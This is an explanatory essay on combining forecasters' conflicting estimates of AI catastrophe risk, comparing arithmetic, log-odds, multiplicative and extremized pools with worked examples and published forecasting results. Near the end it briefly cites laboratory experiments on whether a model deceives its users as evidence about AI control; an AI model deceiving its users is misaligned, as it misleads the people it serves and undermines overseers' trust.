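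Low estimates put a ceiling on the pooled estimate, just as high estimates put a floor under it. If half the weight goes to a model that implies a 0.12% risk, the pooled estimate can't exceed 50.06%, even if the other model implies certain catastrophe. When most estimates are small, people notice the floor far more than the ceiling.

The weight on the highest estimate can account for most of a published average. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected estimates of AI risk based on comparisons with other kinds of event. The estimates from one comparison, involving intelligent species, ranged from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 5.99%, about 425 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%. A 12% weight on the 50% estimate would by itself produce a mean of 6%. With a spread that wide, the arithmetic mean depends largely on how much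 weight the highest estimates get.

### Where the weights come from

Counting the forecasters who use each model is a poor way to set weights, because the law of total probability sums over hypotheses, not people. A model shared by nine forecasters appears only once in the sum.

Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, interprets the weight one person gives to a single peer's opinion. Romeijn starts from the result that the arithmetic pool can match an ordinary Bayesian update on the peer's opinion, but only if the listener expects, before hearing the peer's estimate, that it will on average equal their own. Under some further assumptions, the weight on the peer equals the probability that the peer would endorse the claim if it were true minus the probability that the peer would endorse it if it were false.

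Suppose you think a colleague would call a technology dangerous 70% of the time if it were dangerous and 40% of the time if it were not. The colleague's weight is then 0.3, the difference between those two rates. Someone who raises the alarm about every new technology gets a weight of zero, and so does someone who dismisses every alarm. Like a credence that the colleague's world model is right, the weight comes from your opinion of the colleague's judgement, though the two are not the same. The number of people who agree with the colleague doesn't affect the weight.

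The weights must also stay the same from one question to the next. Trusting a security specialist more about misuse and a machine learning researcher more about loss of control can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Of the two forecasters, one assigns 19% to loss of control and 1% to misuse, and the other assigns the reverse. If each gets full weight on the route where their own estimate is 19%, the pooled figures are 19% for loss of control, 19% for misuse and 80% for no catastrophe, which add up to 118%. This problem doesn't arise when the weights are credences in whole world models, because a model is either right or not for all the questions at once.

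In *Learning from Others*, Bradley concludes that when a listener has reason to defer to experts, arithmetic averaging of their opinions is compatible with Bayes' rule only in trivial circumstances. For example, a listener who defers fully would adopt 0.12% after hearing only the sceptics and 20% after hearing only the concerned group. This treats each group as certain to be right, so the listener can't consistently give each a 50% chance of being right.

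Someone who treats the estimates as rival hypotheses doesn't defer to either group in this way. If they hear only the sceptics, they learn what the sceptical model implies but still think the model may be wrong. So the arithmetic pool is right for a listener who already has some opinion about which model is correct, but it doesn't show them how to form that opinion from the experts' numbers alone.

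### When both models are partly right, or neither is

In practice, world models are seldom mutually exclusive. Suppose the sceptic's estimate is low because they expect slow progress in AI, and the concerned forecaster's is high because they think advanced AI will be hard to control. Both could be right. Progress may be slow or fast, and control may be easy or hard, which gives four possible cases. If the four are equally likely, and the risk is 20% when progress is fast and control is hard but 0.12% in the other three, the mixture is 5.1%. This is still an arithmetic average of the two forecasters' estimates, but it gives the lower one three times the weight of the higher.

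Averaging can fail badly when two people each hold part of the truth. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a coin tossed twice. You see the first toss land heads, and a friend sees the second land tails. Between you, you know that the sequence was heads then tails. But if you each assign probabilities to the four possible sequences and average them arithmetically, that sequence gets only one third. Another third goes to two heads, which your friend has ruled out, and the rest to two tails, which you have ruled out. Arithmetic averaging loses what you knew between you because it treats you and your friend as rivals, which you were not. A geometric pool over the four sequences correctly gives heads then tails a probability of one.

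Treating the estimates as rival hypotheses also requires each one to be what a single world model implies. If a forecaster has already allowed for the chance that their model is wrong, their 0.12% or 20% combines several models.

Finally, all the proposed models may be wrong. A listener can add a term for this case to the law of total probability, but must then estimate the risk in it. If the listener gives 45% to each of the two models and 10% to neither, the two models contribute 9.05 percentage points, and the total lies between 9.05% and 19.05%, depending on the risk if neither model is right. A listener who ignores this third case and splits the weight evenly between the two models gets 10.06%, which is equivalent to assuming that the risk is also 10.06% if neither is right.

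The possibility that a model is wrong matters most when its estimate is very low. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which looked at safety assessments of particle physics experiments, argues that a risk assessment gives only the probability of a disaster assuming its main argument is correct. Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion, but allowing for flaws in its argument would raise this to one in 100,000. A reader who is 90% sure that the original figure should stand would still estimate the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction can be applied to a sceptic's estimate of 0.12%. If there is a 5% chance that the sceptical model is wrong, and the risk in that case is 20%, the overall risk is about 1.1%, almost all of it from the possibility that the model is wrong.

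## Estimates as noisy readings of one quantity

Suppose that neither camp is simply right or wrong. The sceptic and the concerned forecaster are both trying to work out the same number, and each misses it by some amount, like two cheap thermometers in one room. In log-odds, the model is

yᵢ = x + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the log-odds that person i reports, x is a value shared by everyone, and eᵢ is that person's error. If the shared value for the running pair were 1.7%, the sceptics' error would be −2.67 and the concerned group's +2.67.

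Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, fitted a fuller version to forecasts by 2,365 people on 166 geopolitical questions. In their model, a person's log-odds equal the shared value multiplied by a constant for that person's group, plus independent, normally distributed error. A group is overconfident if its constant is above 1, which pushes estimates away from 50%, and underconfident if it is below 1. The constant matters because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so if everybody overstates the risk by the same amount, the average will too.

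### What the shared value could be

A thermometer measures the temperature of a room, but it is less obvious what forecasters of a one-off AI catastrophe are measuring, since the catastrophe will either happen or not.

People who treat estimates as noisy readings of one quantity usually take that quantity to be the credence an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing all the available evidence. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the best estimate anyone could make from the forecasters' combined information. "Best" means that no other way of using the information would lead to better decisions on average. This value need not be 0% or 100%, even for an event that happens only once. Before a US Senate election, someone who knew every available fact would still be unsure which party would win control.

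Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, point out that a "true" probability is open to many philosophical objections. Even if one exists, they find it hard to believe that forecasters see it with independent errors. At best, they say, we have to imagine people applying the same procedure to the same data and making many small mistakes. That might describe students doing a long calculation, but it is a poor description of people who disagree about whether advanced AI will be hard to control.

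The ideal reasoner is also a problem, because Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a credence but not which credence to start from. If two flawless reasoners could start in different places and end at 0.12% and 20% on the same evidence, there is no single x for the estimates to measure. The log-odds pool would still return 1.7%, but that would not be an estimate of anything. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one credence.

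A listener can partly avoid this dispute by defining x as the credence they would reach if they had all the evidence and made no mistakes. That value may well exist, but a forecaster who started from a different prior will miss it for reasons other than random error, and averaging may not remove the difference.

### Why forecasters average in log-odds

If the model holds, the average of the reported log-odds is x plus the average of the errors. If the errors are independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average of n errors has a standard deviation of s/√n. With 100 readings, the typical error of the average is a tenth of that of a single reading.

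Averaging works on any scale where the errors balance out, and the argument for using log-odds is that errors in percentage points don't. As Baron and colleagues explain, if the shared value is 90%, an estimate can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. Averaging probabilities therefore tends to pull the result towards 50%, which is upwards for a small risk.

The running pair of estimates shows how strong this effect can be. If the shared value is 1.7% and every forecaster is off by 2.67 in log-odds, half upwards and half downwards, then half will say 20% and half will say 0.12%. Averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%, but averaging their probabilities gives 10.1%. Collecting a thousand more estimates of the same kind would not bring the average probability any closer to 1.7%.

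Baron and colleagues assume that errors balance out in log-odds as a convenient approximation, but errors could easily be lopsided on this scale too. Someone who writes "one in a million" to mean "negligible" may be too low by 7 or 8 in log-odds, and people who exaggerate a small risk are seldom that far off in the other direction. Using the median requires only the weaker assumption that each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the median is little help with only two estimates.

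### The record on resolved questions

In 2021 the researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended the log-odds pool as the default for combining forecasts, mainly because it had scored well. The main evidence came from *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts by more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Its method averages the log-odds, then multiplies the result by a constant fitted to the data, and it beat several widely used alternatives. According to Sevilla, the plain log-odds pool also beat the arithmetic pool and the median. *Aggregating forecasts*, a summary of the research, adds that the real forecasts did not follow the statistical distribution the method assumes. The method's success is therefore evidence that it works, but not that people's errors fit the model's assumption.

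Sevilla also cites a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions. The two pooling methods did about equally well, but the individual probabilities all lay between 5% and 95%, where the choice between the methods makes little difference.

Responding to Sevilla, a forecaster who writes as Simon M compared the pools on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

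| Method | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The log-odds pool scores best in both columns. But giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the pooling method, so the arithmetic pool with those weights beat the log-odds pool without them.

Mennen offered another explanation for results like these. Averaging log-odds usually gives a result further from 50% than averaging the probabilities directly. If forecasters are too cautious as a group, any method that pushes the result away from 50% will score better, whether or not log-odds are the right scale for averaging. Simon M's figures give this some support, since Metaculus forecasters were considerably underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards.

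Sevilla tested Mennen's explanation by pushing both pools outwards, each by the amount that gave it the best score on the Metaculus data. If Mennen were right, the two pools should have tied. They tied on the Brier score, but the log-odds pool did better on the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. This is only modest evidence for log-odds, because Sevilla chose the amounts after seeing the outcomes.

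Eric Neyman has given a reason to expect good logarithmic scores from the log-odds pool even if the estimates are not noisy readings of one quantity. Suppose you will lose −ln(q) points, where q is the probability you gave to whatever happens. With the running pair, copying the estimate of a randomly chosen camp would lose you 4.17 points on average if there is a catastrophe and 0.112 if there is not. Reporting the log-odds pool instead reduces the average loss by 0.095 points in either case, and no other report guarantees a larger reduction. The arithmetic pool reduces it by 1.87 points if there is a catastrophe but by only 0.006 if there is not. If the penalty is the squared error, the arithmetic pool gives the best guarantee. Neyman's result is about protecting a score against the worst case, so it doesn't establish how probable a catastrophe is.

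Comparisons from 2026 use AI systems as forecasters and are less favourable to log-odds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared the combined forecasts of 1,121 pairs of language models with the best single model in each pair's group. Neither pooling method had a clear lead. With equal weights, the arithmetic pool matched or beat the best model for 70 pairs and the log-odds pool for 52. The log-odds pool came within 5% of the best model's score slightly more often, for 375 pairs against 345.

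When Peng and colleagues instead learned the weights from about half of the questions, chosen at random, and tested them on the rest, weighted sums of probabilities succeeded for 28% of pairs and weighted sums of log-odds for 7%. The weights did not have to add up to 1, so the weighted sums of probabilities could also scale down every forecast, which an ordinary arithmetic pool cannot do. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, also found that learned combinations of 15 language models' forecasts beat the log-odds pool, the arithmetic pool and the median on 94 market questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. Both results suggest that choosing good weights for the forecasters matters more than choosing the right kind of average.

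*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes the closest match to the noise model, because it ran the same AI forecasting system five times on each question and the runs differed partly by chance. Even so, averaging in log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. Log-odds had a practical advantage when a run crashed, because the run counted as 50%, which is zero in log-odds and so distorted the average less.

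### Would the record carry over to AI risk?

We could use a scoring record to choose a pool for AI risk if it contained many questions on which half the forecasters said 0.12% and half said 20%. The log-odds pool of those forecasts is 1.7%, and the arithmetic pool is 10.1%. Under the Brier score, the log-odds pool would score better if fewer than 5.9% of the events happened, and the arithmetic pool would score better if more did, because 5.9% is halfway between the two pools.

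The published averages mix questions like that with many others on which both pools give nearly the same answer. One reader asked Simon M to repeat the comparison for questions with wide disagreement, where the choice of method matters most.

Even a good record on such questions might not transfer to AI risk. On an ordinary forecasting site, an extremely low estimate often comes from someone who has noticed that the deadline is next week or that the vote has been cancelled. Other forecasters can check this, and people who are often wrong lose influence as questions resolve. The AI risk camps have kept their positions through long discussions of the same arguments, and there are no resolved questions about catastrophe to show which camp deserves more weight.

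In a reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the researcher Ege Erdil simulated how extreme estimates can come from better information. In the simulation, a probability starts at 50% and moves up and down as information arrives, until the event is decided. Each expert looks at it once, at a random moment, and reports what they see. The experts are all well calibrated, but nobody knows who looked last. In a wide range of settings, averaging their log-odds beat averaging their probabilities, and the advantage grew as the probability became more volatile. On average, the experts with more extreme estimates had looked later, so they deserved more weight.

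Mennen first objected that the simulated experts were overconfident, then withdrew the objection as a misreading and praised the model. Log-odds averaging does do better in this model, and for a good reason, but the experts' estimates are not noisy readings of one quantity. The expert who looked last knows everything the others know, so that expert's estimate is right and the others are out of date. The correct credence is an arithmetic average, weighted by each expert's chance of having looked last. Log-odds averaging does well because it gives more weight to extreme estimates, roughly as those chances do.

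How far the weight should shift depends on where the probability started. Suppose two experts report 0.12% and 20%. If the probability started at 50%, the expert at 0.12% has seen it move much further. Erdil's model then implies that the expert at 20% has less than an 8% chance of having looked last, however volatile the probability is, and that the correct answer is below 1.7%. If the probability started at 0.12%, only the expert at 20% has an estimate that has moved, so that expert is more likely than not to have looked last, and the correct answer is above 11%.

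The simulation therefore favours a low figure for AI risk only if an uninformed person should start near 50%. Someone who thinks unprecedented catastrophes deserve a tiny starting probability should draw the opposite conclusion and treat 20% as the estimate that took more evidence to reach. Erdil considers such models weak evidence about which method to use and gives more weight to real forecasting records.

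### Pooling before or after the news

Sevilla's main theoretical argument for the log-odds pool is *external Bayesianity*. A pool has this property if people get the same result whether they pool their estimates and then update on news, or update separately and then pool, provided the news favours the event by the same ratio for everyone. Only weighted log-odds pools have this property.

Suppose the news is five times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, say 50% against 10%. Each camp multiplies its odds by five, so the sceptics move from 0.12% to 0.60% and the concerned group from 20% to 55.6%. With equal weights throughout, the results are:

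| Method | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Arithmetic pool | 35.9% | 28.1% |

The log-odds pool gives the same answer whether the group pools its estimates before or after the news, because the news adds ln 5 to each camp's log-odds and therefore to their average. The arithmetic pool's answer seems to depend on the arbitrary matter of when the group meets. A group that met in the morning, before the news, would end the day more worried than one that met in the evening.

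The mismatch comes from keeping the weights equal after the news. The sceptics gave the news a probability of 0.12% × 50% + 99.88% × 10%, or 10.05%. The concerned group gave it 20% × 50% + 80% × 10%, or 18%. The concerned group predicted the news better, so a listener who began with equal camp weights should now give it 18 / (18 + 10.05), or 64.2%, and the sceptics 35.8%. The evening average with these weights is

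0.642 × 55.6% + 0.358 × 0.60% = 35.9%

This is the same as the morning group's answer.

Mennen goes further and thinks external Bayesianity is a bad property for a pool that treats everyone equally. If one expert expected a piece of news and another did not, the news is evidence about the experts, and a pool with fixed weights does not use that evidence. Sevilla replied that pooling by itself provides no new evidence about the experts. That is true, but the news does provide it. A listener who treats the estimates as noisy readings should learn from the news too. If it points towards catastrophe, it is a little more likely that the low reading was too low.

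Sevilla regards the property as a weaker argument for log-odds than the scoring record. The property isn't an argument for log-odds for a listener choosing between rival world models.

### From a best guess to a credence

Suppose the noise model is right that there is a shared value x and that people's errors are independent and symmetrical in log-odds. Then the average of the log-odds, which corresponds to 1.7%, is a good estimate of x. But a listener who is still unsure about x needs one more step to reach a credence in catastrophe.

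One of Mennen's readers proposed this model, with true log-odds plus normally distributed noise, as a case where averaging log-odds must be correct. Mennen replied that the method fails even with a single forecaster, and the reader withdrew the claim. If the forecaster reports the true log-odds x plus noise, then x could be higher or lower than the report. By the law of total probability, the listener's credence is the average of the *probabilities* that these possible values of x imply, weighted by how plausible each value is. Because the conversion from log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear, this average differs from the probability at the average log-odds.

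For a small risk, moving up in log-odds always changes the probability more than moving down by the same amount. Starting from 1.7%, moving down by 2.67 lowers the probability by about 1.6 percentage points, while moving up by 2.67 raises it by 18.3.

To get a figure for the running pair, we need to know how noisy the readings are and what the listener believed beforehand. We can estimate the noise from the gap between the two readings, which is 5.34. This implies a standard deviation of 5.34/√2 = 3.77 for each reading and 3.77/√2 = 2.67 for their average. Suppose the listener has a *flat prior*, meaning that before hearing the estimates they thought every value of x in log-odds was equally plausible. After hearing them, their beliefs about x follow a normal curve centred on −4.055, with a standard deviation of 2.67.

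On this curve, x is as likely to be above 1.7% as below it, but the average probability of catastrophe is 10.3%. About three quarters of that average comes from the one-in-six chance that an ideal reasoner's credence would be above 20%.

This is very close to the arithmetic pool of 10.1% because the two estimates lie exactly one standard deviation below and above the centre of the curve. Replacing the curve with an equal chance of either estimate therefore keeps the same average and standard deviation in log-odds, and turns the calculation into an arithmetic pool. With only two readings, the noise model gives almost the same credence as the rival-hypotheses view.

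Neither assumption behind the 10.3% is secure. Two readings give a very poor estimate of how noisy readings are. If the listener makes the standard allowance for this by replacing the normal curve with a t-distribution, the credence rises to about 21%. The result also depends heavily on the listener's prior, because the two readings disagree so much. A listener who began with a normal curve for x centred on 0.09%, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, would end at 0.9%. One who began with a curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 3, would end at about 20%.

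In special cases, the log-odds pool itself is exactly the right credence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive one in which two forecasters start from 50%, have independent evidence, and each report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. The correct answer is to halve both log-odds and add them, which is the same as averaging them. For the running pair, this would mean that the sceptics' evidence really supports 3.4% and the concerned group's supports 33%. It is hard to see why anybody would believe both about AI risk. In another case, two forecasters repeat identical evidence, but they would then give the same number, and any average would return it.

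### How many readings are there?

More readings narrow the curve and move the credence towards the log-odds pool. If 22 people give independent estimates with the same average and the same standard deviation of 3.77, the standard deviation of the average falls to 3.77/√22 = 0.80, and the credence falls to 2.3%. With thousands of independent readings, the credence would be almost exactly 1.7%. The argument for a low figure therefore depends on having many readings with independent errors.

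People who share sources tend to share mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, then n readings are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived this result in 1985, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. It assumes that everybody's errors are equally large and equally correlated. As n grows, the value approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million forecasters are worth no more than two independent ones.

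The table applies the formula to readings with the running pair's average and a standard deviation of 3.77, again with a flat prior.

| Number of readings | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent readings | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 10.3% |
| 22 | 0 | 22 | 2.3% |
| 22 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 3.9% |
| 22 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 10.6% |

A correlation of 0.5 cancels the whole benefit of the 20 extra people. Results from AI forecasters also suggest that extra forecasters can add little, and shared errors are one likely reason. When Peng and colleagues combined models' probabilities in weighted sums with learned weights, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the best model in 11 of 16 groups. Sets of three did so in 12 groups, and sets of four or five in 11.

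The last row of the table may still be too low, because it was calculated with 3.77 as the full size of each person's error. An error that everyone shares moves all the estimates together, so it does not show up in the spread between them. At a correlation of 0.5, the spread reflects only half of the variance of each person's error. If 22 people's estimates have a standard deviation of 3.77, each person's full error has a standard deviation of 5.34, and the credence rises to 17%.

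The formula also assumes that any two people are equally likely to share a mistake, which is doubtful for AI risk. Two sceptics probably have more errors in common than a sceptic and a concerned forecaster do. In the extreme case, everybody in a camp makes the same error and the two camps' errors are independent. The 22 people then provide two readings, one per camp, and the credence is 10.3% again.

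## Estimates as independent evidence about one event

Any average of two estimates lies between them, so averaging is a poor way to combine estimates from forecasters who each know something the other doesn't. Suppose two engineers inspect different parts of a dam, and each becomes a little less worried that it will fail. Somebody who hears from both should be less worried than either engineer, because each engineer has seen only some of the reassuring evidence.

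### Multiplying the odds

Suppose two forecasters start from the same odds, O₀, and then collect separate evidence that moves one to O₁ and the other to O₂. By Bayes' rule, O₁ is O₀ times the likelihood ratio of the first forecaster's evidence. A listener who knows O₀ and O₁ can therefore work out that ratio, O₁ / O₀, without seeing the evidence.

If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability of finding both is the product of their separate probabilities, whether or not the event is going to happen. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply too:

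combined odds = O₀ × (O₁ / O₀) × (O₂ / O₀) = O₁O₂ / O₀

Both estimates already include the starting odds, so dividing by O₀ avoids counting those odds twice. With n forecasters, the combined odds are the product of all n odds divided by O₀ to the power n − 1.

Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* includes an example with two experts who each estimate 25%, or odds of 1:3. If both started at 50%, the rule gives combined odds of 1:9, or 10%. If both started at 10%, it gives combined odds of 1:1, or 50%. One of Mennen's readers adds a case in which three people start at even odds and reach 1:2, 1:3 and 1:4. Their combined evidence supports odds of 1:24, or 4%, although the lowest of their own estimates is 20%.

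Dietrich and List call this method multiplicative pooling and derive it from one requirement. If one person learns something new, the group's final opinion should be the same whether that person learns it before the group pools its estimates or the whole group learns it afterwards. Only multiplicative pools meet it. Suppose one of the two forecasters in the running pair finds evidence that favours catastrophe by five to one. If the forecaster finds it before pooling, the log-odds pool rises from 1.7% to 3.7%, but if the whole group learns it after pooling, the estimate rises to 8.0%. The log-odds pool gives one forecaster's discovery only half its weight in log-odds because it averages the forecasters' evidence instead of adding it.

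### The starting point decides the answer

The table applies the rule to the running example of 0.12% and 20%. It also shows the evidence each camp must have had if it started from the given prior.

| Shared prior | Sceptics' evidence | Concerned group's evidence | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 to 1 for catastrophe | 250 to 1 for | 23% |
| 1% | 8.4 to 1 against | 25 to 1 for | 2.9% |
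| 10% | 92 to 1 against | 2.25 to 1 for | 0.27% |
| 50% | 832 to 1 against | 4 to 1 against | 0.03% |

Depending on the prior, the same two estimates can support a combined estimate higher than both or lower than both. If the prior was 0.1%, the sceptics' estimate is also slight evidence for catastrophe, and the combined estimate is above 20%. With a prior of 50%, the concerned group's 20% is evidence against catastrophe, so the combined estimate falls to a quarter of the sceptics' estimate. For two forecasters, the combined estimate falls outside the range of their estimates whenever the prior does. It equals the log-odds pool of 1.7% only if the prior was also 1.7%.

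With more forecasters, the prior matters even more. Suppose eleven people say 0.12% and eleven say 20%, each on independent evidence. If their shared prior was 1%, the combined probability is 99.9%. If it was 10%, the combined probability is about 1 in 5 billion billion. Neither figure is credible, which is a good reason to doubt that 22 AI risk forecasters could have 22 independent bodies of evidence.

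There is no agreed prior for an AI catastrophe. The estimates Freitas Groff collected from just one kind of comparison span a wider range than the table covers.

One way to avoid choosing a prior is to multiply the odds and leave out the division. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) propose this as a rule of thumb called Upco in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. In one of their examples, a doctor is 97% sure of a dosage, and an equally qualified colleague who worked it out separately is 96% sure. Averaging would make the doctor less confident even though the colleague has confirmed the answer, whereas Upco raises the doctor's confidence to 99.9%. Easwaran and colleagues call a result outside the range of the estimates "synergy" and consider it a strength of the rule.

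For a yes-or-no question, however, leaving out the division is the same as assuming a prior of 50%. Under Upco, a sceptic at 0.12% who heard a concerned forecaster say 20% would drop to 0.03%, because the rule treats a peer's estimate of 20% as four times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. That may be reasonable when two people have watched a horse race and one gives a horse a 20% chance of having won. It is strange for an estimate of AI risk, because 20% is high by the standards of most surveys and usually comes from someone who is worried. Easwaran and colleagues don't claim Upco is right in every case, and they offer a modified version for people who share background knowledge.

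The forecasters may also have started with different priors. Dietrich and List suggest combining the individual priors into a group prior, for instance by geometric pooling, and then applying everybody's evidence to it. Suppose the sceptics began at 0.1% and the concerned group at 10%. Then both groups have found modest evidence for catastrophe, 1.2 to 1 for the sceptics and 2.25 to 1 for the concerned group, and they disagree mainly about the prior. Geometric pooling gives a group prior of 1.0%, which rises to 2.8% after applying both groups' evidence.

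To calculate this, a listener needs each person's prior and current opinion. Dietrich, writing separately about group beliefs, recommends that people report both, which would spare them from describing their evidence. AI risk surveys usually ask only for the current opinion, and many respondents would struggle to say what they believed before they knew anything about AI.

### The three cards

Even a listener who knows the prior can draw the wrong conclusion from the estimates. In an example from Toby Ord, a dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one each to players A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look only at their own cards, and each privately tells you that C has a 50% chance of winning.

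A player holding the king would have said 0%, so neither A nor B has it. C must have the king and is certain to win. The two estimates of 50% together imply a probability of 100%, even though any average of them is 50%.

The multiplication rule fails here too. C started with a one-third chance of winning, which is odds of 1/2, so the rule gives combined odds of 1 × 1 / (1/2) = 2, or 67%. The players' evidence is not independent once the outcome is fixed. If C does not have the king, A or B must have it, so learning that A doesn't would prove that B does.

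Two estimates of 50% could also come from two people discussing a coin that nobody has tossed yet, in which case the right answer is 50%. As with the lottery and the virus, no rule that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

### Extremizing

Forecasters seldom know as much about each other's information as the card players do. A common compromise is *extremizing*, or averaging the estimates and then moving the result further from 50%. Baron and colleagues explain why this can help. Each forecaster stays closer to 50% because they know they are missing information, but the group as a whole is missing less. If everybody says 60% and each person has different evidence, someone who knew all of it could be much more than 60% confident.

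Baron and colleagues' method amounts to multiplying the log-odds of the pooled estimate by a constant. On 80 questions about international events, the best constant for the median forecast was 1.78 among people who rated themselves relatively expert on the question and 2.34 among the others. This fits the explanation, since experts presumably already had more of the evidence and so shaded their forecasts less toward 50%. But the constants were chosen after the outcomes were known, so the fit will look somewhat better than it would have if they had been chosen in advance.

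These constants push estimates away from 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that estimates should be pushed away from the base rate that all the forecasters started from. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. If two forecasters with separate information both say 30%, the combined forecast should be higher than 30%.

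On the log-odds scale, with L̄ for the average of the forecasters' log-odds and L₀ for the log-odds of their shared prior, the general formula is

combined log-odds = L₀ + d × (L̄ − L₀)

This is the log-odds pool when d is 1 and the multiplication rule when d equals the number of forecasters. Extremizing uses a value in between, for forecasters whose information partly overlaps. With d = 1.5, the running pair's log-odds pool of 1.7% falls to 0.23% if the prior was 50% and rises to 6.7% if the prior was 0.1%. Someone who extremizes an AI risk estimate by pushing it away from 50% is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that people with no information should put the chance of catastrophe at 50%.

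### When extremizing is safe

The card game is a bad case for extremizing because the second player's information reduces the forecast error more than the first's. Before anybody speaks, the best forecast for C is one third. Hearing from A removes a quarter of that forecast's expected squared error, and then hearing from B removes the other three quarters.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study the opposite case, where each additional expert helps less than the one before. They call such information *substitutes*. In the simplest version, weak substitutes, learning what one more expert knows must reduce the listener's expected squared error at least as much after hearing from a few experts as after hearing from those same experts and others.

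This condition is not quite enough to make pooling work. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two experts each know the answer or each hold half of a code that reveals it. On average, the second expert adds exactly as much as the first, so the condition holds. But when each holds half the code, both say 50%, and a listener who hears only their numbers learns nothing about the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore use a stronger condition, *projective substitutes*, which requires that giving any two groups of experts the same additional expert's information never makes the first group worse at predicting what the second believes.

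Under the stronger condition, they compare simple methods by how much of the possible improvement over the prior each one guarantees. With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 50% of the improvement that someone with all the information could achieve. Averaging guarantees 71%. Averaging and then extremizing away from a known prior guarantees 76%, and no other method can guarantee more. With seven experts, the figures are 14%, 25% and 31%.

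The recommended push is moderate: d is about 1.3 for two experts and approaches 1.73 for large groups. This is because the method has to allow for both independent and identical information among the experts, and a larger push would work well in the first case but badly in the second.

Sevilla tried these values of d on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Extremizing away from 50% improved the log-odds pool's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, and extremizing away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", improved it to 0.106. This supports using a base rate, although nobody could have known the 36% exactly in advance. Neyman has pointed out that the theory concerns averages of ordinary quantities, not log-odds, and that it is unclear what the prior is for a mixed set of questions. For an AI catastrophe, there is no set of resolved questions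 from which to take a base rate.

### Separate samples that should not multiply

Forecasters with entirely separate information can still lack independent evidence. One of Mennen's readers imagined two people who each draw a large sample from the same urn and find that about 25% of the balls are black. Both put the chance that the next ball is black at 25%. The right combined answer is still about 25%, but multiplying their odds from a prior of 50% would give 10%. Mennen replied that the samples aren't independent evidence, because each person can expect the other to find the same proportion.

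In one of Lichtendahl and colleagues' models, the right combined estimate depends on the size of the samples. Suppose two people initially think every proportion of black balls is equally likely, and each draws two balls, both black. Each should put the chance of another black ball at 75%. Someone who saw all four draws should put it at 83%, which is higher than either estimate but below the 90% that multiplying their odds gives. If each person had drawn 100 balls, 75 of them black, both would say about 75%, and so would someone who had seen all 200.

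Much of the evidence about AI risk is like a sample from the urn. Experiments in two laboratories on whether a model deceives its users, for example, both provide evidence about how hard advanced AI will be to control. Even if we knew exactly how hard that would be, the probability of catastrophe might be well below 1. Multiplying two forecasters' estimates of catastrophe would therefore overstate what the second experiment added.

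Multiplication works in such cases if it is applied to opinions about an objective chance. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Dietrich showed that Upco then in effect adds another person's evidence to one's own. In the urn example, we would multiply the two people's opinions about each possible proportion of black balls, then use the result to calculate the probability for the next draw. To do the same for AI risk, we would need to know how plausible each forecaster finds every level of underlying danger, which can't be worked out from a single estimate such as 0.12% or 20%.

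### Different information or different interpretations?

Dietrich and List distinguish two extreme cases: people may have different private information in addition to what they share, or they may have the same information and interpret it differently. Multiplicative pooling suits the first case. In the second, there is no extra evidence to add. If several people study the same documents and all conclude that the risk is 10%, their agreement gives the group no reason to move away from 10%. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for this case, mainly because it satisfies external Bayesianity.

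Easwaran and colleagues doubt that the line between the two cases is always clear. They describe two people trained to tell the sex of newly hatched chicks, who look at the same chick and put the chance that it is male at 70% and 90%. If they noticed different features, they may have different evidence, and Upco gives 95%. If they responded to the same features with different confidence, an average of around 80% is more sensible. Neither can explain which features they are responding to, so they may not know which is true.

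When two people read the same report on AI risk, one may notice a weakness in an experiment while the other recognises a pattern from earlier work. Although the report is public, these observations are in a sense private information until the readers explain their reasons to each other.

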